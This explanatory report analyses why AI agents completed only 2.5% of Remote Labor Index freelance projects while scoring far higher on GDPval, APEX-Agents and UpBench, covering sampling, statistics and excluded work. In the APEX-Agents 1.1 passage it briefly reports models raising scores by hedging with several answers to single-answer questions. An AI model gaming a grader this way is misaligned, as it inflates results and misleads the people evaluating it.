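# Why AI agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 while scoring far higher on other job benchmarks

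## The study behind the 2.5% figure

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare AI systems. Its tasks are 240 freelance projects of the kind people do on a computer and sell online, such as animated advertisements, floor plans, browser games and data dashboards. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco, and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, released it in October 2025 with scores for six AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or a desktop. The best of the six, a commercial agent called Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*).

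That score is more than a year old, and newer agents have scored much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for the best agent in July 2026. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of 41.3% for the model the company launched that November.

By 2025 AI models did well on exams of expert knowledge and on tests of single skills, especially programming, but it was hard to tell from those scores how much paid work the models could take over. The RLI was meant to measure that directly. The RLI paper cites an earlier benchmark from 2025, SWE-Lancer, that consists of real freelance software jobs. The AI Safety Newsletter, which the Center's staff write for nontechnical readers, therefore overstated slightly when it described the RLI as the first benchmark to collect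 computer work from the real economy. The RLI was broader than SWE-Lancer, covering architecture, video, audio and product design as well as code.

Scale AI explained in its launch post that freelance work suited the purpose because each project comes with a written request, a price and a finished product. A tester can give an AI agent the same request and compare its output with the work a person sold. The company wanted to know whether an AI could "be the freelancer" from start to finish, rather than help a freelancer with parts of the job. This distinction matters because an agent that does nine tenths of a project well and spoils the rest fails that project on the RLI, even though a freelancer who started from its work might save hours.

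### One project, from brief to finished files

Each project has a brief, input files and a reference deliverable. The brief is the client's written description of the work. The input files are whatever the worker needs to start, such as photographs, measurements, a voice recording or a spreadsheet. The reference deliverable is the set of finished files that a human professional made for the brief. The same professional supplied the brief and the input files, which gives some assurance that a person could do the job with the material provided.

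One of the briefs that Mazeika and colleagues print in full comes from a client who wants five short animations to market a new earbud design. The important features are the silicone tips, a stem that the owner can swap out for a replaceable battery, a sleek charging case, and the marking that tells left from right. The brief includes three images of the earbuds, from the back, front and top, as well as one of the battery swap and one of the case. The client expects the animations as MP4 files, plus 3D models of the earbuds and case in a format that other 3D programs can open, such as FBX.

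The folder contains no 3D model. The worker has to build one from flat pictures, work out the shape of any parts the pictures don't show, make the surfaces look like silicone and plastic, plan a movement for each clip, then render and export everything. There are four features and five clips, so the worker also has to decide what the extra clip is for. A freelancer completed the project, and the resulting clips and models are the reference deliverable. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, attempted the same project, and its attempt is one of the failures that the paper illustrates.

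Other projects were much smaller or much larger. One client wanted two Halloween-themed Facebook ads that combined supplied recipe pictures with three lines of text about a sale, and Manus produced a version that passed. Another sent a scanned floor plan, site photographs and measurements of an apartment. They wanted three bathroom designs with at least three rendered views each, six furniture layouts, a clean redrawing of the original plan, and separate plans for the lighting, the electrical equipment, the floor finishes and the toilet. The headline score counts the ads and the apartment equally, as one project each.

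### How the makers collected 240 projects

Most of the material came from Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers by the job. The researchers posted a job advertisement for each category of work they thought they could test, and recruited 358 freelancers with verified accounts. On average, these freelancers had already done 89 jobs on the site, worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364.

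The researchers mostly bought copies of work that the freelancers had already done, paying $15 to $200 per sample and $41 on average. The original jobs had cost more, with a median price of $200 and an average of about $633. The freelancers also reported how long each project had taken and what it had cost.

This produced 550 projects, and the team kept 240. They dropped projects that depended on information missing from the files, required contact with a client, or had results that the graders could not view in a web browser. They replaced company names and logos with invented ones and blurred clients' faces. They also put every brief under the same three headings (work description, provided material, deliverables), keeping the client's wording where they could. According to the paper, 207 projects came through the category advertisements, 7 from freelancers hired for more unusual work,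 and 33 from work the team found online and used with the author's permission. Those add up to 247, so either the team removed seven in a final round of cleaning or counted seven twice.

The test is more realistic than most of its kind. Most of the briefs began as requests from clients who wanted the work and paid for it, and nobody designed them to be easy or hard for AI. The prices and hours are less certain. Freelancers reported them from memory or records, often in round numbers, and some prices are a professional's estimate of what it would cost to remake the work.

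Freelancers also chose which past jobs to sell. Someone with 89 to pick from probably does not offer the worst of them, and the researchers then kept only work that a reasonable client would accept. The human work in the comparison may therefore be somewhat better than ordinary freelance work. The paper contains no measurement of this difference, which would matter most for an agent close to the human standard, and none of the six agents was close.

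### Six agents, and six projects at most

A model such as GPT-5 cannot open a folder or save a video without a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, time and a budget. Manus and ChatGPT agent are finished products with their own scaffolds. The researchers supplied the scaffold for the other four models. Every agent received the brief, the input files and a list of the file formats the graders could open.

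Human graders then compared each AI deliverable with the human professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judged the AI's deliverable at least as good as the human's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The dollar column below adds up what human professionals had charged for the projects each agent completed, though the agents themselves were not paid.

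| Agent | Maker | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Human price of those projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2.1% | 5 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 1.3% | 3 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0.8% | 2 | $210 |

Mazeika and colleagues give percentages and dollar amounts, but the project counts can be calculated from the scores on the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Scores of 2.50, 2.08, 1.67, 1.25 and 0.83 percent correspond to six, five, four, three and two successes out of 240 projects. The 2.5% figure therefore represents six completed projects, four more than the lowest-scoring agent completed.

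The paper describes a private set of 230 projects for scoring and ten others released as public examples, but the published scores don't match a total of 230. Six out of 230 is 2.6%, and two out of 230 is 0.9%. Presumably the graders scored all 240. The difference of about a tenth of a percentage point doesn't affect the argument.

With only six successes, luck matters. Scale Labs states that the automation rate has no confidence interval, so the one that follows is a new calculation and not a published result. Treat the 240 projects as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and ask which underlying success rates fit six successes reasonably well. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small proportions, gives the 95% interval as

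(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 6/240, n is 240 and z is 1.96. This comes to (0.0330 ± 0.0213)/1.016, or about 1.2% to 5.3%. An agent with a true rate of 5% could have landed on six with some bad luck. An agent with a true rate of 10% would have expected 24 successes and almost certainly could not have. The finding that agents failed nearly everything is therefore solid, while the decimal in "2.5%" carries very little information. (The projects were not really a random draw, since the makers filtered them heavily. The interval applies to projects collected in this way and not to remote work at large.)

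The ranking is even less reliable. The widest gap in the table is between Manus, with six successes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two. In the case most favorable to Manus, it also succeeded on both of Gemini's projects, so the two agents differ on only four projects, all won by Manus. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, so even this gap could easily be chance. The dates also complicate the comparison, because Manus produced the vast majority of its deliverables in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 or Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

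The paper also reports an Elo score, which works like a chess rating and is better for comparing agents. Graders look at two agents' deliverables for the same project and decide which comes closer to completing it, so failed attempts also provide information. The human professionals' score is set at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 411, so a grader would prefer Manus's work a little under two thirds of the time. That is a modest lead, and both agents score far below the human professionals.

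The interval above does not account for grading mistakes. The researchers rechecked every deliverable that had passed, so the six are unlikely to include many undeserved successes. To look for good work that graders had wrongly rejected, two of the paper's co-authors re-examined one AI deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no errors, which puts the rate of wrongful rejection at no more than 5.8% with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, graders would have wrongly rejected more than 13 of the 234 projects that Manus failed, over twice the number that passed. The true number is probably much smaller, because many of the AI deliverables had glaring faults that graders could spot quickly, but 50 cases are too few to establish that on their own.

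The agents did worse by value than by count because the projects they completed were, on the whole, cheaper than average. The projects Manus completed had earned their human makers $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 paid for the whole set. Ranking the agents by value also changes their order. Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth $322 more in total.

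### What the 2.5% does not measure

The 2.5% figure is a share of projects, not of jobs or workers. An architect's job, for example, includes many projects, along with site visits, phone calls and dealings with the planning office. The 358 freelancers supplied the material for the RLI, and no one measured whether any of them lost a client to an AI.

The paper's wording also makes it easy to misread 2.5% as the share of tasks within a job that agents can do. In one caption, Mazeika and colleagues write that agents automate "at most 2.5% of tasks on RLI", where a "task" means an entire project. A project like the earbuds animations contains dozens of smaller tasks in the everyday sense, and an agent may do many of them properly and still fail the project. If a model could handle half of the steps in every project but finish none, its automation rate would be zero. The rate is therefore compatible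 with AI being quite useful to a freelancer or not useful at all.

The RLI leaves out several kinds of remote work, including tutoring and project management, and its makers acknowledge that an agent with a perfect score might still do worse than people at these. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, expect progress on the RLI to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that its projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. Hinchcliffe, who is much more alarmed about employment, also cautions that the 41.3% is not a forecast of the share of the world's jobs that will disappear.

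The 2.5% figure, or six projects out of 240, is a narrow measurement but, within its limits, a fairly reliable one. In the autumn of 2025, agents given an entire freelance project almost never returned something a client would accept. Yet Mazeika and colleagues also cite OpenAI's GDPval, another new benchmark of professional work, and describe AI models as near human parity on the kinds of tasks it covers, such as writing, web search and administration. Both teams set out to test AI on economically valuable work and published within weeks of each other, but only GDPval found near parity.

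## Scores of the same models on other job benchmarks

On GDPval, the best model at launch matched or beat a professional's work 47.6% of the time, nineteen times the top score of 2.5% on the RLI. Claude Opus 4.1, which led GDPval, was not among the six agents tested on the RLI, and Manus, which led the RLI, was not among the seven models tested on GDPval, so some of the gap could come from the choice of systems. Several models now have scores on more than one job benchmark, so the same model can be compared across benchmarks to see how much of the gap remains.

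### Four other benchmarks

OpenAI published GDPval a few weeks before the RLI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, selecting those that people do mostly on a computer and that earn the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The main measure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work as good as or better than the human's. OpenAI says the tasks take a human 7 hours on average, although the paper's summary table gives a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of 4.

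APEX-Agents is narrower and its tasks are shorter. It was made by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to build tests and training data for AI developers, and *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) announced it on January 21, 2026. Its 480 tasks are divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days acting out a client project, and agents must search the emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) puts the average human time at 1.82 hours per task, based on the task writers' estimates. Other professionals who did 96 of the tasks from scratch took an average of 1.37 hours, against an estimate of 1.70 for those same tasks, so the true average for the full set is probably closer to an hour and a half. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest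 score at launch, meeting every requirement on 24.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 was statistically level with it at 23.0%.

The oldest of the four is SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino and colleagues at OpenAI published in February 2025. It consists of software jobs from Upwork that clients had already paid freelancers to do, and the paper's title asks whether AI models could earn $1 million from such work. Three of the paper's four authors later worked on GDPval.

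Upwork has a benchmark of its own, UpBench. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, took 322 jobs that clients had posted on the site and paid for, each with a fixed price and a single payment. Experienced freelancers wrote the requirements for each job and graded the results. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. The team then gave the agents a second attempt at failed jobs, with a freelancer's written feedback, and GPT-5's total rose to 33.5%. (They did not test second attempts without feedback, so some of that gain may come from simply trying again.)

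Upwork (2025) said it chose simple, well-defined projects for UpBench that an agent had a reasonable chance of completing. Such projects account for less than 6% of client spending on Upwork, so they are not typical of work on the site.

### The same models side by side

In the table below, Grok 4's RLI score comes from Mazeika and colleagues, and the other RLI scores come from Scale Labs. The GDPval scores come from two OpenAI product announcements, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* for the first two models and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) for the third. The APEX-Agents scores come from Vidgen and colleagues, except for the Opus 4.6 score, which comes from Brand and Burnham. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

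| Model | RLI | GDPval (win or tie) | APEX-Agents (original version) | UpBench | Differences in setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 38.8% | 18.3% | 19.6% | RLI: command-line scaffold, effort unknown. GDPval: web search and a code tool, apparently high effort. APEX-Agents: high effort, no web. UpBench: minimal scaffold, no web |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% and 2.5% | 70.9% | 23.0% | – | RLI: default effort (2.1%) and medium (2.5%). GDPval: extra-high effort. APEX-Agents: high effort, no web |
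| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% | – | – | RLI: inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, effort unknown. GDPval: OpenAI's own run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | – | 18.4% | – | RLI: thinking mode on, effort unknown. APEX-Agents: high effort, no web |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | – | 30% | – | RLI: inside Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. APEX-Agents: Mercor's scaffold, no web. Effort unknown for both |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.3% | – | 18.4% | – | RLI: effort unknown. APEX-Agents: high effort, no web |
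| Grok 4 | 2.1% | – | 15.2% | – | RLI: command-line scaffold. APEX-Agents: Mercor's scaffold, no web |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | – | – | 19.9% | RLI: command-line scaffold. UpBench: minimal scaffold, no web |

OpenAI has published two GDPval scores for GPT-5. Its announcement gives 38.8%, labeled "wins or ties". The GDPval paper gives 39.0% in a table of cost savings, labeled "Win rate", which it defines as how often graders rated the model's work better than the human's. If the paper's figure left out ties, it would be well below 38.8%, so the paper's label is probably imprecise and both numbers include ties.

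GPT-5 scored 37 percentage points higher on GDPval than on the RLI. The gap between the top scorers on the two tests is 45 points, so the choice of models accounts for about 8 points of it. The choice of models explains none of the proportional difference, because GPT-5's GDPval score is 23 times its RLI score, while the ratio between the top scorers is 19.

Every model in the table does much worse on the RLI than on any other benchmark. In relative terms, the gap is smallest for Opus 4.5, whose APEX-Agents score is about five times its RLI score, and even that gap is too large to be luck. Opus 4.5 completed nine of the 240 RLI projects, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 2.0% to 7.0%. Vidgen and colleagues report an interval of 15.5% to 21.3% for the same model on APEX-Agents.

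The differences in setup are a more serious worry, since no row compares a model under identical conditions. The mismatch is worst for GPT-5.2. OpenAI ran it on GDPval at the highest effort setting, while the RLI's testers used the default and medium settings, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that more effort improves GDPval scores. But GPT-5.2 completed six RLI projects at medium effort, and it would have needed to complete 170 to match its GDPval rate. Going from default to medium added one project, so going up two more settings seems very unlikely to have added the other 164.

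GPT-5 scored about twelve times higher on UpBench than on the RLI, even though it had fewer tools on UpBench. Its UpBench scaffold had no web access and only light tools for reading attachments and saving files. On the RLI, it had a command line, web access, and separate models for generating images, speech and video. A generally poorer scaffold therefore can't explain its lower RLI score, though the RLI scaffold may have been badly suited to that benchmark's projects.

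The APEX-Agents scores probably understate some models' ability for a reason unrelated to setup. While writing the tasks, Mercor's professionals could try them on GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and then make them harder. Those three models scored almost the same, at 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the task writers did not have, scored 23.0% and 24.0%. Tuning the tasks against Gemini 3 Pro would explain why Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, beat it by almost six points. This is a guess, because Grok 4 was not available to the task writers either and scored only 15.2%. If it is right, GPT-5 would have scored higher on tasks that were not tuned against it, and its true gap with the RLI is wider than the table shows.

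GDPval scores also poorly predicted RLI scores for the three OpenAI models. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the GDPval rate rose by 32 points, from clearly below the professionals to clearly above them, but the RLI count rose by only one or two projects. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the GDPval rate rose by only 14 points, while the RLI count rose from six projects to fifteen. Effort and scaffold changed between the models, and counts this small are noisy. Still, someone who followed only GDPval in December 2025 would have expected a big jump in freelance work that did not happen until later.

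### How much payment can explain

Mazeika and colleagues stress that their projects come from real transactions, while experts wrote the GDPval and APEX-Agents tasks to test AI. GDPval's tasks have a median dollar value of $147, but no client paid these amounts. OpenAI calculated them by multiplying estimated hours by the typical wage for the occupation. Perhaps the work clients pay for is harder than the tasks experts write for a test.

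UpBench helps test whether the RLI's scores are low because its projects are real, paid work. UpBench's jobs come from the same marketplace as most of the RLI's projects, clients paid for all of them, and two of the same models attempted both sets. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the UpBench jobs but 1.7% of the RLI projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9% and 0.8%. So real, paid work does not by itself push scores down to the RLI's level. GPT-5 also did about as well on UpBench as on the invented tasks of APEX-Agents. SWE-Lancer's jobs were real and paid too, but it is a weaker comparison because it covers only software and came out before any of the agents on the RLI, so its launch scores are for different models.

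GPT-5's scores give a rough idea of how much room is left for payment. The 23-fold gap between GDPval and the RLI splits into two steps:

38.8 / 1.67 = (38.8 / 19.6) × (19.6 / 1.67) ≈ 2.0 × 11.8

The first step, from GDPval to UpBench, goes from invented tasks to paid jobs, and the second goes from one set of paid jobs to another. If payment explained the whole first step, it would account for a factor of two, leaving a factor of nearly twelve between two benchmarks that both use paid jobs. Even the factor of two may overstate the effect of payment, because GDPval and UpBench also have different pass rules and GPT-5 had better tools on GDPval.

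Because Upwork picked simple jobs, its results may not show what makes paid work difficult. A typical paid job could well be harder than a typical invented one, in which case the split above understates the difference between paid and invented jobs. But the explanation would then be the content of the jobs, such as how much they ask for and what kind of files the client wants back, and payment would be at most a sign of it. These features can be compared directly.

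The UpBench and RLI results may also both be accurate, because an agent can complete one in five easy Upwork jobs and still complete almost none of a broader selection. If GPT-5 could do a fifth of the simplest 6% of Upwork's business and nothing else, it would be doing about 1.2% of the total. The four RLI projects it completed were worth 0.8% of the value of the whole set. This comparison is rough, because UpBench's completion rate counts jobs, not dollars, and GPT-5 could presumably do some work outside the simplest 6%.

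### Epoch AI's side-by-side review

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham compared the RLI, APEX-Agents and GDPval.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 (10 public) | 480 (all public) | 1,320 (220 public) |
| Origin | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models | Experts wrote them |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
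| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Web access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge | Experts, who compare human and AI work | An AI judge with a rubric | Experts, who compare human and AI work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The 74% is the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, which had 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard version at extra-high effort had 50% wins and 21% ties, so it trailed by only three points on the combined rate but by ten on wins alone.

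Brand and Burnham consider the tasks in all three benchmarks too self-contained for a high score to indicate full automation. In each, the agent gets one written request, works alone and hands in one set of files. It can't ask what the client meant, show a draft or get a correction. The tasks also leave out context that an employee has to keep in mind, such as the company's policies, habits and strategy. Brand and Burnham think this problem is greatest in GDPval, because its tasks supply exactly the right files and nothing else. The RLI's projects are just as self-contained, but that is closer to how freelancers really work.

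Some evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's benchmark, GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened its prompts to less than half their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the short versions, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Brand and Burnham would expect high scores to lead people in these professions to spend less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it. They compare this to the change coding agents had already made to programming. That seems a reasonable reading of a high score, but it does not help much to explain the RLI's low one. The RLI and GDPval are about equally self-contained, and APEX-Agents, the messiest of the three, has scores between theirs. The RLI's low score is therefore not due to its tasks being closer to messy office work. The table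 also counts against the idea that scores simply fall as tasks get longer, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but GDPval has the highest score.

### Where the scores stood in late 2026

Two different numbers are now called GDPval. The first is OpenAI's win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which people judge a model's work to be as good as or better than a professional's. In April 2026 OpenAI reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The measure seems to be getting worse at separating the best models. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI built for harder questions and greater accuracy, scored 82.3%, below the standard GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored slightly below GPT-5.4.

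The second is GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models only with one another. Brand and Burnham note that the version they looked at contained no human work and that another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, did the judging. Like the RLI, GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, but its reference point is a model instead of human professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866, although the next two models are within the margin of error.

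On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 266 points translates into a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−266/400)) ≈ 0.82

A judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's about 82% of the time. Unlike OpenAI's percentages, this figure compares a model with a cheaper model rather than with human professionals. Converting it into a rate against professionals would require adding human work to the comparison.

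On September 8, 2026, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, replaced the benchmark's original 480 tasks with 240, 80 per profession, that experts had checked three times for unclear instructions. They also introduced a new AI judge that gives no credit for hedging, because models had been raising their scores by offering several answers to questions that have only one. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version at first with 68.6%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* then showed Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, at 75.5%, and a later copy of the same ranking in Mercor's *APEX newsletter* puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%.

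The scores of 24.0% in January and 82.4% on the new version aren't directly comparable, since Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that clearer tasks raised scores overall. The size of this effect can be estimated for one model, Fable 5.1. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists the top three models in each profession on the original tasks, and Fable 5.1 has 65.4% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. It isn't in the top three for law, where third place is 66.5%, so its average over the three professions can't have been more than about 62.5%. It has 68.6% on the new version, so at least six points seem to come from the change of version, though the margin of error on the new score alone is almost five points. Mercor (2026) also warns that running a different revision of its agent, the software around the model, may make results non-comparable with its published ranking.

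The same list includes Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than those in the table above. It scored 15.8% on the RLI in July 2026, and the list gives it 67.4% in law and 53.2% in banking on the original APEX-Agents tasks. These two scores may be more lenient than those in the APEX-Agents paper, which ranks models by the share of tasks on which they met every requirement. Mercor's page describes its ranking measure as the average share of requirements met. GPT-5 scored 32.9% on the lenient measure, about twenty times its RLI score, while its strict score was eleven times its RLI score. Fable 5's law and banking scores are between three and four and a half times its RLI score. The gap has therefore shrunk a great deal in proportion since October 2025, but it has grown in percentage points, from 31 for GPT-5 on the lenient measure to 37 or more for Fable 5, because scores rose on both benchmarks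 and started much lower on the RLI.

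## Which kinds of work each benchmark sampled

GPT-5 completed about 20% of the jobs in UpBench but less than 2% of the projects in the RLI, even though Upwork was the main source for both. The two teams selected jobs for nearly opposite reasons, and such choices can greatly affect a benchmark's scores. Upwork left out complex jobs because it thought AI agents were ill suited to them, while the RLI team left out most writing because AI could already do a lot of it.

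### From 64 categories to 23

Upwork sorts work into 12 broad headings and 64 categories, which range from bookkeeping to game design. Mazeika and colleagues used this scheme to decide where to look for projects. They wanted categories in which most jobs are complete projects rather than open-ended contracts. A freelancer also had to be able to do the work remotely and alone, without talking to the client or using the client's live systems, and graders had to be able to judge the result straight away in a web browser.

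The paper lists 18 categories that the researchers ruled out from the start. That should leave 46, but the paper gives the number as 43 in one place and 45 in another. (It also mentions leaving out most legal categories, while the list contains only two of the four. If the researchers forgot to list a third, 45 would be right.)

The 240 projects that remained after the later collection and checks came from only 23 categories, so this stage removed more categories than the initial rules did. The final list omits virtual assistance, accounting and bookkeeping, e-commerce development, scripts and utilities, and everything under IT and networking. (The list names only 22 categories, so one of these may have remained.) Mazeika and colleagues don't explain each loss. Server work is hard to show in a browser, which might explain its absence. Accounts are not hard to show, but perhaps accountants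 could not sell files containing their clients' data.

The remaining projects are mostly work that people look at or listen to. According to Mazeika and colleagues, 13% are video and animation, 12% are 3D modeling and CAD (computer-aided design), 11% are graphic design, 10% are games, 10% are audio, 7% are architecture and 6% are product design. The researchers count music composition separately, at about 6%. Upwork includes it in audio, which would make audio the largest category, at about 16%. Grouped this way, these seven categories account for three quarters of the benchmark. The other 16, which include web development, data analysis, translation and contract law, make up about 60 projects in total.

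The rule that graders must be able to see or hear the result, which Brand and Burnham give as the reason for this skew, can't be the whole explanation, because the grading platform also displays Word files, spreadsheets, PDFs and computer code. The researchers left out blog posts, which would have been very easy to show, for a different reason.

### The missing writing projects

The 18 excluded categories include content writing, professional and business writing, and sales and marketing copywriting. Upwork's writing heading has one other category, editing and proofreading, which was eligible but does not appear in the final list. Mazeika and colleagues explain that AI can already complete many content-writing projects, so these "would not provide much information to include".

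The Remote Labor Index excluded whole categories of work. It did not test individual projects on AI models and drop the ones they passed. Filtering that way would have guaranteed a score near zero, which would have meant very little. Some writing remained in the categories it kept, and reports were among the few things that agents did well.

Excluding easy projects makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, because a project that every agent passes doesn't help tell agents apart and takes as much work to grade as any other. But the RLI is also presented as a measurement of AI's ability to automate remote work. For that purpose, the sample has to include easy work in its proper proportion, and leaving it out lowers the result.

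Nobody has published a pass rate for the missing projects, so the size of the effect is unknown. The arithmetic is simple, though. If writing makes up a share w of all projects, and agents pass a share p of the writing and a share r of everything else, then

overall rate = w × p + (1 − w) × r

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that writing is 20% of projects and that agents pass 60% of it. With the RLI's 2.5% for the rest, the overall rate is

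0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 12% + 2% = 14%

The agents are no better than before, but the score is more than five times as high.

Both made-up numbers are probably on the generous side. For the share of writing, there is a rough check in Freelance Informer's *The most active freelancer markets in the world*, which gives figures from the company Remote for the kinds of freelance projects that clients post. Content writing has 8.2% and business writing 6.8%, or 15% together. However, the 20 shares in the table add up to about 152%, so many projects must count under more than one label. Scaling the total back to 100% would put writing at about 10%. (Marketing has the largest share, 32.8%, and presumably includes a good deal of copywriting, so the true figure could be higher.)

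GPT-5's win-or-tie rate on GDPval, which contains a lot of writing, was 38.8%, well short of 60%. If writing made up 10% of the projects and agents passed 40% of those, the overall rate would be about 6%. Including writing might have somewhat more than doubled the RLI's top score, or multiplied it by five or six.

Including writing projects would not have raised GPT-5's RLI score to its 38.8% on GDPval. Even if GPT-5 passed 60% of those projects, they would have to make up nearly two thirds of the benchmark. Writing makes up roughly that share of GDPval, but not of freelance work.

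### Work left out for other reasons

Most of the other exclusions were unrelated to what AI could already do, and they did not all affect the score in the same direction. The reasons and examples in the table come from Mazeika and colleagues. The effects on the score are judgments, since nobody tested agents on the excluded work.

| Work left out | Example | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
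| Work that involves talking with the client | Tutoring | Raises it, because agents would probably fail most of this work |
| Work in a team | Project management | Raises it, for the same reason |
| Work on a client's live services | Testing a client's website | Probably raises it, because agents were weak at operating software through a screen |
| Work whose results take time to appear | Search engine optimization | Unclear, because the results are uncertain but much of the output is text |
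| Most legal work, because of personal information | Public law | Probably lowers it, because the output is mostly text |
| Anything a web viewer cannot display | Desktop applications | Probably lowers it, because programming was one of AI's strengths |
| Copying data from small websites or ones that forbid bots | Data collection | Lowers it slightly, because agents did well at retrieving data |

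These effects can't cancel out, because the score is so close to zero. Suppose that agents would fail every project that involves talking with a client, and that such projects make up a fifth of the market. Adding them to the RLI would lower the top score from 2.5% to 2.0%. Adding the same amount of writing, at the 60% pass rate used above, would raise it to 14%. Leaving out very hard work therefore barely raised the score, while leaving out easy work may have lowered it a lot, so the selection of work probably made the score lower than a fair sample of remote work would have.

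The Remote Labor Index rightly warns that it also leaves out work that agents may find harder. That omission will matter more as scores rise, but the missing easy work is the bigger problem for the October 2025 scores.

### What the other benchmarks sampled instead

UpBench drew its jobs from the same marketplace but kept writing and excluded complex work. The sample jobs that Upwork published include a 500-word medical blog post, an Italian translation of a web page about airport parking, a spreadsheet of US bank branches copied from a website, and five simple screens for a booking app. Clients budgeted between $10 and $200 for 90% of UpBench's jobs, while half of the RLI's projects cost $200 or more. Yi and colleagues mention design among UpBench's types of work, but Upwork's description of the dataset does not list the marketplace's "design and creative" category. That category supplied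 nearly half of the RLI's projects, even without counting illustration, logos and game art.

OpenAI started from occupations rather than a marketplace. Patwardhan and colleagues looked for occupations that people do mostly on a computer. They took each occupation's task list from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had an AI model label every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. Each of the 44 occupations they chose supplied at least 30 tasks to the benchmark, regardless of how many people work in it.

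The resulting tasks were very different from the RLI's. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, with answers usually in Microsoft Office files. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quote in Excel. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. A third requires an email answering a question about a retirement savings plan. At least half of the tasks require one output file or none, whereas the RLI's earbuds project requires five videos and a set of 3D models.

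GDPval includes some video, audio and CAD work, but much less than the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues counted 72 file types in the RLI's projects and 24 in GDPval's. Brand and Burnham find the lower scores on the RLI unsurprising, partly because AI models are generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text.

Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that depend on personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. The RLI has similar exclusions, so these explain little of the difference between the same model's scores on the two benchmarks. The benchmarks' treatment of easy work explains more of it. OpenAI screened out tasks that looked like about five minutes' work, but it did not exclude any kind of work on the grounds that models already did it well.

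APEX-Agents covers the narrowest range of work, with only three professions, and its answers are usually short. Vidgen and colleagues report that 422 of the 480 tasks require a text message and the other 58 require a new or edited file. One task requires a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The work is in finding the right figures, because each simulated client project contains an average of 166 files, many of them irrelevant to the task, along with email, chat and calendar applications.

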